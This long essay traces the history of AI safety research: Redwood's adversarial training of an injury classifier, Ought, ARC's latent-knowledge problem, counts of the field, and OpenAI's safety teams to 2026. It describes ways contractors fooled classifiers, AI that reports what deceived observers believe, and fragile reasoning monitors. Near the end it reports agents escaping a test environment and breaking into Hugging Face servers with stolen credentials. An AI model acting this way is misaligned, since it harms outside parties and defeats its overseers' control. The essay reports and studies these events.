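Open Philanthropy initially gave Redwood about $9.4 million, considerably more than CHAI's first grant, which covered five years. By early 2023 Redwood had received just over $21 million, about $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Around a third of the total paid for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. According to Redwood Research, people from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Christiano's new research centre often worked there.

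Redwood recruited almost entirely from the effective altruism movement, and Shlegeris said the contacts he had made while recruiting for MIRI helped greatly. Some engineering jobs did not require experience in machine learning. Redwood also ran a bootcamp that taught people to program neural networks. It had between 6 and 15 research staff over its first two years.

MIRI, which had long doubted that anyone could align systems built from neural networks, helped Redwood recruit. MIRI's *October 2021 Newsletter* (2021) encouraged supporters to apply for jobs at Redwood, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see "more real alignment research of this type".

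### A filter for injuries

In August 2021, Redwood began its first project, which Christiano had proposed. Redwood wanted a language model that could continue a story without ever writing that a character was injured. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) described the project as work in progress and explained why he considered it a reasonable alignment project.

Researchers used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophes. Most alignment experiments measured how well a system did on average, but an AI that controls something dangerous might do irreversible harm the first time it fails. Such failures may be too rare to show up in ordinary training. Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, raised the further difficulty that no computer program can determine what counts as a failure, so people had to judge each example.

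*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two parts. A generator takes three sentences of a story and produces a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence adds an injury. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another.

The generator was GPT-Neo, retrained on fan fiction. The classifier was DeBERTa, a smaller open model with 304 million weights. Contractors labelled 166,210 examples for its first round of training, and about 10% of the examples contained an injury. If a contractor was unsure, the researchers counted the example as containing an injury.

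Redwood then ran three rounds of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that fool it. Researchers had used this method to make image classifiers robust to tiny changes in a picture, but Redwood's contractors could write any story they liked.

| Round | Source of the new examples | Number used in training | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote stories and watched the classifier's score | 1,492 | 46% |
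| 2 | GPT-3 reworded the first round's successful tricks | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors rewrote stories with a special editing tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The editing tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. In one example that fooled the classifier, a character insists that his injured hand is fine and another answers, "It's your only one!" The reply implies that he has lost the other hand without mentioning an injury.

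### What the filter achieved

Redwood set the threshold so that the system rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of an injury, which meant discarding about a quarter of harmless sentences. People who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences still found them almost equally good, preferring the filtered one 49.4% of the time. Stories leave room for this kind of caution because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* pointed out, it is normal for a hero to be saved at the last minute.

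Yudkowsky had asked how many harmless continuations a filter would have to exclude to catch all the violent ones. The answer was more than a quarter, because a filter that excluded that many still let some injuries through.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
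| Average time to fool the classifier without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure, but it made no visible difference on ordinary stories, where the low threshold had already removed nearly all the injuries. The test was also too small to detect much of a difference, since two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

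The classifier let through roughly 2 injuries in a test of about 100,000 sentences. That would be a very good result for a spam filter, but the aim was to miss none. At the same rate, a system that checked 100 million sentences would miss about 2,000 injuries.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that the remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated ten examples that had fooled each version of the classifier, without knowing which version each example had fooled. The worst of the ten for the final version only implied that a character's father was dead. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they could find worse failures than the contractors had, so the mildness partly reflected how the contractors worked.

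### Redwood's second thoughts

In September 2022 Redwood published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said that the project had fallen "well short" of its target and that an earlier blog post about it had been too positive. The team regretted giving a misleading impression and added a note to the old post.

After the paper came out, Thomas spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and produced a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The sentence clearly describes an injury, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing one, low enough to pass.

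Ziegler blamed several of the team's choices. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the injury, so they wrote ambiguous examples, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the editing tool, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples without getting better at recognising injuries.

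The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples it did get. In a follow-up test at an ordinary 50% threshold, it labeled more than 99% of new examples made with the tool as harmless, though most of the tool's examples contained injuries.

Ziegler's most interesting criticism was that the injury task mostly tested whether a small model understood stories, so better results might have taught Redwood little about alignment. A classifier that doesn't understand that someone has been hurt will let the sentence through, however well it has learned the rule. The disasters that worried Redwood involved more capable systems. An AI that broke into its own data centre and showed its operators false readings would have to understand what it was doing, and a system with the right aims could choose not to do it.

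Redwood did not consider the project proof that adversarial training fails, because a better-run version might have worked. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment could not show much about whether adversarial training works. When a reader asked why Redwood didn't fix the mistakes and continue, Ziegler replied that this would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer could check.

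### The outside critique

At the end of March 2023 an anonymous group that included two technical safety researchers published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, beginning with Redwood. They thought Redwood had produced some useful research, but too little for its money. They blamed a lack of senior machine learning researchers. Redwood's most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, about as long as a PhD takes. About ten people had already left, some in rounds of layoffs.

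Critics called the failure of Redwood's injury project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, and on one standard test the best systems still misclassified more than half of the images after changes that a person would barely notice. Redwood had attempted something harder without a major new idea. The critics argued that a more thorough look at earlier work could have saved considerable time and money.

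Thomas replied that Redwood had read the literature and consulted experts before starting, but he agreed that the team had made important mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, defended the choice of problem. He did not think Redwood should have avoided it just because most machine learning researchers would have called it infeasible. He added that after any ambitious project fails, someone can explain why it was bound to fail. He thought Redwood's mistake was taking too long to notice that its approach wasn't working.

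Ziegler's account fits Steinhardt's explanation better than the critics', because the team could name fairly simple changes it had not tried. But it also supports the critics' point about experience. Someone who had run many such projects might have retrained the model more often, or checked earlier whether it was learning from the examples.

The critics also compared Redwood with CHAI, which had a similar number of people working on extreme risks. They put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times CHAI's, a figure that seems to include the Constellation office. Without Constellation, Redwood spent about $6.6 million a year, a little over twice CHAI's $3 million. Pay accounted for much of the difference. A fairly junior engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000, while a PhD student in the area received $40,000 to $50,000. Companies paid $200,000 to $500,000 for similar work, so Redwood could not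 have competed for engineers by offering a student's stipend.

The critique also reported burnout, long trial periods and sudden dismissals. Its anonymous authors could not give details without exposing their sources, but one former employee wrote in response that their experience at Redwood had been awful for the same reasons. Thomas said Redwood's most important error was growing too quickly, and that this had contributed to some people's bad experiences. Karnofsky and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had warned him about it more than once.

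The critics also suspected that Redwood's close ties to Open Philanthropy, its main funder, partly explained why such a young organisation had received so much money. Karnofsky was a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and sat on Redwood's board, and many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked in Redwood's office. Personal relationships linked Redwood's leaders and board to people who made Open Philanthropy's grants. A board seat can help a funder notice problems, and Karnofsky did warn of some, but he could not make Thomas act on his warnings. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $10 million in 2022.

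By the time of the critique, Redwood was already moving away from interpretability, the subject it had taken up next. Shlegeris and Greenblatt later said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Redwood probably should not have worked on interpretability. Redwood went on to study how to use AI systems safely even if they might be misaligned.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, had been running experiments for several years before Redwood existed, but its first ones used people instead of AI. Ought was testing an assumption behind Christiano's plan to supervise powerful AI, that a hard question can be split into parts small enough for someone to answer without seeing the whole. It called this factored cognition. If a question can be split this way, people can check each part even when nobody could check the final answer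 directly.

In an experiment published in 2020, Ought's researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was valid, without seeing the other steps or the review. Together, the participants could reject some false claims because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But they often disagreed about individual steps. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with few steps.

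Disagreement is damaging because errors on individual steps add up. If each participant judges a step correctly 90% of the time, a valid five-step argument passes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), since all five judgements must be right. If three people judge every step and the majority decides, each step is judged correctly 97% of the time and the whole argument passes 87% of the time. This works only if people make mistakes independently, and all three may misread a step in the same way when it is ambiguous out of context.

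The result showed that splitting up a question is itself a difficult skill. This skill was also slow to study, because every new attempt needed many people to answer many small questions. The result did not refute Christiano's plan, since Ought tested short arguments and thought that better instructions and more kinds of evidence would help.

### RAFT and Elicit

After GPT-3 appeared, Ought began giving the small questions to language models. To find out which ones a model could handle, Ought and its collaborators released a benchmark called RAFT in 2021. It consisted of 11 text-sorting tasks that people needed done, such as finding reports of harmful side effects in medical texts and deciding whether a research paper was about the safety of transformative AI. A model got only 50 labelled examples per task, about as many as a busy person might be willing to label.

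RAFT uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a system misses cases and when it raises false alarms. Crowd workers averaged 0.735 and GPT-3 averaged 0.627. GPT-Neo, the free model that Redwood used, scored about 0.48, which was worse than a machine learning method from the 1990s. The crowd workers weren't experts, and some tasks required specialist knowledge, so the human score was not especially high. In 2022 university researchers scored 0.758, above the crowd workers' average, with a method built on a freely available model.

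Ought used language models in Elicit, a research assistant that finds papers relevant to a user's question and extracts details such as the number of participants in each study. Ought argued that this was safety work because Elicit worked in steps that a user could inspect. The alternative is to reward a system for good final answers without supervising how it reaches them, which encourages answers that only look good. Ought hoped that useful products built from checkable steps would make the safer method more popular.

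Christiano had noted that developers will not use a safety method that reduces performance too much, and this is a weakness in the argument. The leading labs later made their models much better at reasoning largely by rewarding correct final answers. Elicit did well enough to become a separate company in 2023, with $9 million from investors. It was a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, but it still had to sell a product.

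### Christiano's choice of theory

Christiano had helped start much of this experimental work, but he turned to theory when he left OpenAI. In April 2021, he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working full-time on a new nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A few days later, he explained in *AMA* that he had left largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place to do that.

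ARC wanted methods that would keep working no matter how large neural networks became or how they worked internally. Experiments on GPT-3 could not show that a method would do this. Unlike MIRI's agent foundations research, ARC's work was about systems trained by machine learning. ARC had two researchers in early 2022, Christiano and Mark Xu.

Their first report, published in December 2021, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, because it predicts everything that happens in the vault. The problem is how to train the AI to tell people what it knows.

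The obvious training method, rewarding the AI for correct answers to questions people can already answer, could teach it either of two habits. The AI could say what it knows, or it could work out what a person watching the camera would believe and say that. These answers differ only when the person is fooled, and then the person can't mark them correctly. ARC offered prizes for ways around this problem and paid $274,000 for proposals, but none of them solved it.

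Shlegeris recalled on Redwood's podcast that around this time he and his colleagues thought ARC might reach what felt like a good solution to alignment within a couple of months, but it did not. Redwood planned to test other people's ideas, so it had listed a shortage of theory as one of its likely bottlenecks, and ARC could not supply ideas fast enough.

ARC's work was purely theoretical at first, but in 2022 it started a project to test whether the newest models could do dangerous things, such as copy themselves to other computers and earn money to keep running. According to *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?*, this project became a separate organisation, METR. Three of METR's early employees had come through Redwood's training and recruiting, a benefit of Redwood's work beyond its papers.

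### MIRI's offer for visible thoughts

MIRI also turned to language models in November 2021, the year after its own programme failed. It offered to pay outsiders to write a dataset, but did not set up a team to run experiments. MIRI wanted transcripts of text adventure games, in which one person plays a character and another, the "dungeon master", describes what happens next. The dungeon master would also write down the thoughts behind each description, such as what the other characters want or which part of the plot should come later.

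MIRI offered $200,000 for the first ten book-length transcripts, and another $1 million to anyone who could show how to produce many more. It hoped somebody would train a model on them to write out its thoughts before continuing a story. People could then read the thoughts, and perhaps change them to see whether the story changed too.

This was a departure for an organisation that had tried to avoid neural networks altogether. The idea depends on whether the written thoughts determine what the model does. A model could learn to write notes that its readers find plausible while something else determines its next sentence, much as ARC's guard could learn to report what people would believe.

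Large models soon turned out to need far fewer examples of written reasoning than MIRI expected. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that a large enough model would write out its reasoning after seeing only a few examples, and that doing so made it better at arithmetic and logic. In the comments on Ziegler's account of the injury project, Quintin Pope tested GPT-3 on the exploding-eyes example. It answered wrongly when asked directly but found the injury when told to work through the text step by step. Thomas replied that the example had been designed to fool Redwood's classifier, so a different model's success was no surprise.

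### How much a lab's models would have helped

Redwood's experience does little to show that safety researchers have to work at a lab. Redwood downloaded two of the models it used and paid for access to the third. Larger models were available for free, but it chose a small one for its classifier because it had picked a task that a small model could do fairly well. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do much better but to leave them in much the same position, since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand. The team's worst mistakes concerned what they asked contractors to write and how often they retrained the classifier. A lab's computers would not have prevented those mistakes, though its experienced researchers might have.

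Paying customers could send text to GPT-3 and read its replies, but they could not see its weights, so outsiders could not study what happened inside it. Outsiders could study the inside of GPT-Neo, but RAFT showed that GPT-Neo was much less capable. Anyone who wanted to look inside the most capable models had to work at a company that owned one. Outsiders also could not study dangers that appear only in the largest models until a company had built those models and let others use them.

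The nonprofits now depended on a few people instead of on a lab. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of Redwood's money. Christiano proposed its first project, advised it and sat on its board while running ARC. Redwood had few other people to tell it if he and Open Philanthropy were wrong about which problems mattered.

ARC's tests of new models depended most directly on the labs. OpenAI let ARC test early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and ARC found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. But ARC could not retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and OpenAI did not give it the final version to test.

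## How much research had moved by 2021

Nobody kept a census of AI safety researchers, so measuring the shift means combining rough counts of people, papers and money. These counts suggest that labs and universities together had overtaken the independent nonprofits by 2021. Estimates of the field's size vary widely, mainly because the people who made them defined safety research differently.

### Headcounts

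The best early estimate is by Seb Farquhar, who later joined DeepMind. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), he estimated that MIRI had the largest team at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. He guessed that OpenAI had all of Christiano's time and half of Amodei's, and that Google Brain had the equivalent of about half a full-time researcher. By these figures, the three labs together had the equivalent of five or six full-time safety researchers.

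Stephen McAleese made a much fuller count in September 2022. He listed organisations and used staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with employees to estimate how many people at each did full-time technical work on existential risk from AI. His estimates add up to 277 people, which he rounded to 300.

| Where they worked | End of 2016 (Farquhar) | September 2022 (McAleese) |
|---|---|---|
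| Leading labs | 5 or 6 | 55 |
| University groups | Not counted | 68 |
| MIRI | 7 | 10 |
| Other nonprofits and small companies | Not counted | 64 |
| Everyone else | Not counted | 80 |

"Everyone else" means people who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and did not work at a listed organisation. Some were students, so the university figure is probably too low. Forty of the people at nonprofits and small companies worked for organisations that started in 2022. Without them, labs and universities had 123 of the 157 researchers at listed organisations, or 78%.

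McAleese's range for the total is 99 to 558, and his figures for the labs are among the least certain. He raised his estimate for DeepMind from 5 to 10 and then to 20 as he revised the list. Google's later account of its team's growth suggests that 20 was about right.

He also estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by 28% a year since 2000. This figure is much less useful, because he assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero in its first year to its size in 2022. His curve therefore shows OpenAI's team growing steadily through the winter when it lost most of its safety leaders. Others guessed that there were about 50 full-time researchers in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Some of the jump to 277 must come from counting more kinds of people.

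In 2025 McAleese updated the count to about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in areas such as policy. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had 85 of the technical researchers, which would mean their share had fallen from 20% to 14%. The fall may be an error, because McAleese counted 30 people on Google's team, which had estimated its own size at 30 to 50 the year before. A CHAI researcher objected that McAleese had listed 10 people at CHAI when it had about 18, and that many academics who work on safety belong to no safety organisation. McAleese accepted the second point. He had already suspected, in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that safety research in academia was growing faster than the new organisations.

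### Papers from safety organisations

In December 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI. Its core is about 360 papers, reports and books, dated 2016 to 2020, from 17 organisations that worked at least partly on the subject. Riedel and Deibel credited an organisation if it employed an author or paid for the work, and split the credit equally when several organisations qualified.

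CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), DeepMind and OpenAI produced the most technical papers. The first two were at universities and the other two were labs, though FHI was one of the old institutes and had been at Oxford all along. MIRI was not in the top group, partly because of its secrecy. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries were papers that had first appeared as preprints years earlier.

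Citations were spread far more unequally across organisations than papers were, so unequally that Riedel and Deibel had to enlarge part of their chart to show the smaller organisations. They warned that citations measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. A paper that also interests people who build self-driving cars will easily get more citations than one that only alignment researchers read.

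One result puzzled them. The number of technical papers fell in 2020, when everything else about the field suggested growth.

| Technical safety research in the database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from anyone | 92 | 82 |
| Total with blog posts included | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel found no convincing explanation for the fall, and cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data without one. The pandemic might seem to explain it, since most of the fall was in conference papers, but conference papers on strategy and governance increased that year. Riedel and Deibel also had more trouble finding recent work, because organisations are slow to update their lists and review articles cover only earlier work. That should have affected governance papers too.

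In the table, papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32, so the whole decline came from inside them. This may show where research was going, but Riedel and Deibel had not tried to find every outside paper, and a more thorough search could change both numbers.

### The argument over what to count

Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that someone would probably have written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors in 2016, objected that this favoured researchers at well-known safety organisations. The database included a paper on robust image classifiers that Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student, wrote with co-authors at DeepMind, but omitted another he wrote the same year without DeepMind co-authors, which had four times as many citations.

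Steinhardt's best example was verification, which means proving mathematically that a network will behave correctly. He thought the database would have included papers on verification if a few people at MIRI had written them and other academics had ignored them. University researchers had found promising methods in two early papers, and many more papers had followed, but the database omitted one of the first two, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. He thought a paper should not be disqualified because it had persuaded other researchers to work on a problem.

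Riedel replied that he would rather drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers than add everyone else's. He was not an expert in the field, the database was a side project, and he could not judge which of thousands of robustness papers mattered for advanced AI. These are fair practical reasons, but his stricter rule would greatly reduce the count of safety research by excluding much of the robustness work that Open Philanthropy had paid professors to do.

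Other people counted research by subject, regardless of the researchers' motives. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used search terms for robustness, interpretability and reward learning. *The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory, reported about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022. That total includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which few of the people in this history would have called alignment.

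Gavin Leech took a middle position in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew that 37 of them were full-time. He guessed that universities did about a third of the safety work by people in or near effective altruism. Then he added academics in neighbouring subjects. Between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If 0.5% of 90,000 did useful work, for example, that would be 450 researchers. Leech assumed that their work was worth 80% less per person than dedicated safety research, so they would be equivalent to 90 dedicated researchers.

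Buck Shlegeris thought the discount should be much larger, because the core problems probably need people who are trying to solve them. He pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, but also two that seemed more significant from dedicated safety researchers in a single year. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he happened to know. Neither had a systematic way to value the research, and the size of the academic contribution depends almost entirely on how it is valued.

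### Safety at the machine learning conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, with separate categories for fairness and ordinary reliability.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | Papers on any subject | Safety as a share of all |
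|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Only 66 of the papers, under 3%, date from 2021 or earlier. By 2021, safety researchers had moved into machine learning labs and universities, but safety was still a tiny part of what machine learning researchers published.

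The early figures are probably too low. CHAI alone published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, nearly as many as the study found for the whole field in 2020 and 2021 combined. Some of CHAI's papers went to other conferences, and some were not about safety. But a model given only an abstract will also miss safety papers described as ordinary reinforcement learning, and many authors had reason to describe their work that way in those years. The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

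Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Many of the robustness papers were the kind Riedel wanted to exclude, so his rule would make the early numbers even smaller. Interpretability overtook robustness in 2023 and is the largest topic over the whole period, with 657 papers. Training models to be aligned is second with 457, and robustness is third with 298. Agent foundations has 27 papers.

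To find out who led the work, the study searched the full texts for safety organisations and funders. MATS led 48 papers, Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* notes that its rules sometimes credited Mila with papers its members had only helped with. When papers with any co-author from an organisation are counted, the labs come first, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Lab researchers evidently help with many projects that other people lead. But these totals include papers up to 2026, mostly from the last three years, so they are poor evidence about who led the field in 2021.

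### Where the money went

Farquhar estimated that spending on AI safety, including strategy and outreach, rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.6 million in 2016. For technical work in 2016, he attributed about $1.8 million to MIRI, $1.6 million to the three labs and about $1.2 million to everyone else, mostly academics. He calculated the lab figure by guessing how much staff time went to safety and multiplying by $300,000 per researcher. He warned that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit job for OpenAI might cost ten times as much without doing ten times as much good, so spending could grow faster than research.

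Grants are easier to add up. The table covers the main grants Open Philanthropy made between 2016 and 2021 to the labs, universities and nonprofits in this history.

| Type of recipient | Grants included | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | CHAI ($17.7 million), other professors ($13.1 million), PhD fellowships ($7.2 million) | $38.0 million | 45% |
| Leading labs | OpenAI | $30.0 million | 36% |
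| Independent nonprofits | Redwood ($9.4 million), MIRI ($6.9 million) | $16.3 million | 19% |

The table leaves out $4.38 million that MIRI received from Open Philanthropy in 2020, because some of it may have come from grants already included. Adding all of it would raise the nonprofits' share to only 23%. The table also omits grants to FHI and Ought, and all money from other donors, which was very important to MIRI. The totals count money promised, some of which may not have been spent on safety research by 2021. CHAI's largest grant was due to last until 2026, and OpenAI could spend its $30 million on anything.

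The biggest omission is the labs' own spending, which they did not publish. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each, McAleese's 55 lab researchers would have cost $16.5 million a year, compared with an average of $14 million a year for the grants in the table. $300,000 is likely too low for people who trained large models, so by 2022 the labs were probably spending at least as much on safety research as Open Philanthropy had been giving to the whole field. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, more than all the grants in the table, though only part of that paid for safety research.

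### Newcomers and people who moved

A lab's safety team can grow without anyone new taking up the subject if researchers join it from nonprofits. Farquhar noted that several key researchers moved from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. Because the teams had only two or four people, a few such moves accounted for much of their size.

People who moved from nonprofits cannot explain much of the later growth in labs and universities. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours guessed, off the top of his head, that about 30 people worked on technical safety in 2017. Even if all 30 had been in labs and universities by 2022, they would have made up only a quarter of the 123 researchers McAleese counted there, and in reality some stayed at MIRI or left the field. McAleese's numbers are also uncertain, but both his and Todd's would have to be badly wrong for movers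 to be the majority. MIRI's research staff also grew over these years, which would be odd if labs had been hiring away most of the nonprofits' researchers.

The conference papers show the same shift, though mostly after 2021. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that the study could check in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, far too few to explain the difference.

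These counts do not track individual careers, so they cannot distinguish students who started out in safety from established researchers who took it up. Anca Dragan and Percy Liang were already machine learning professors and did not have to move. The people who did move had influence out of proportion to their number. Leike, for example, later led OpenAI's alignment team.

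## Whether working inside the labs gave safety researchers influence, after 2021

Researchers who joined labs before 2021 expected to work with the best models and have some say in how companies used them. They also hoped safety would become a respectable subject people could make careers in. By 2026 it was respectable, and OpenAI alone had about 200 people working on it. It is harder to establish whether those people could change a company's plans, and most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI.

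### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to align AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Six years earlier, the company's whole safety team had been Amodei and Christiano.

Access to a lab's models made the team's best-known experiment possible. Collin Burns, a former Open Philanthropy fellow, and his colleagues described it that December in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization". They wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. No such AI existed, so they used a model about as capable as GPT-2 in place of the human supervisors. It labelled examples, with many mistakes, and the team trained GPT-4 on those labels.

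On language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That was below what it could do with correct labels but well above its teacher, so it was not just copying its teacher's mistakes. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how OpenAI trained its products. Outsiders could not have run this experiment because they could not retrain GPT-4.

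Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the 20% it had promised. The promise was hard to enforce because it covered four years and OpenAI had not specified how much the team would get each year.

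Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue much the same research. He had been unable to make OpenAI keep its promise, but he could take his skills to a competitor, which existed only because earlier safety researchers had left OpenAI to start it.

### Models that only insiders can study

The argument for access has become stronger since then, because outsiders who study the best public model are studying something the companies have already surpassed. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

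Some problems also show up first inside a lab. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the labs read this text to catch bad behaviour. In OpenAI's newest generation of models, Astra, the reasoning became harder to monitor, and the researcher Tomek Korbak helped look for the cause. Korbak and two colleagues had warned that this kind of monitoring was fragile before any of them worked on it at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Outsiders could therefore foresee the problem, but finding its cause in Astra required access to the models.

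Safety researchers' access to the labs' models has not yet led to a dependable way to align them. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune (2026).

### A board that could not dismiss Altman

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board, and the funder hoped that a director could influence the company when it mattered. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley then left the board.

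In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched recorded testimony in which McCauley said the directors had doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A board in that position depends on others in the company for information, and this one also needed the staff to accept its decision.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk's side the same day. She said OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on products, and that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Late in 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team too. She could have looked for another job at the company, but saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left.

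Zico Kolter, one of the robustness researchers Open Philanthropy had funded, testified for OpenAI, whose board he joined in August 2024. According to KTVU, he said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety, and he put its safety staff at about 200. His count included people who build guardrails, write rules for models and investigate misuse.

Campbell and Kolter may both be right. OpenAI greatly expanded the safety work that its products needed while it closed teams that studied the longer-term effects of AGI. It dismantled another of these, Joshua Achiam's mission alignment team, in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

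On 18 May the nine jurors at the trial took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their verdict, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### Pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information needed for a task. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) traces much of that autumn's turmoil to this incident. Over the next three months OpenAI held back its own work several times.

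| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| From August | Its largest planned training run | The same |
| From late September | Training of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access |
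| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the August measures. In September, the research model exploited a configuration error, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

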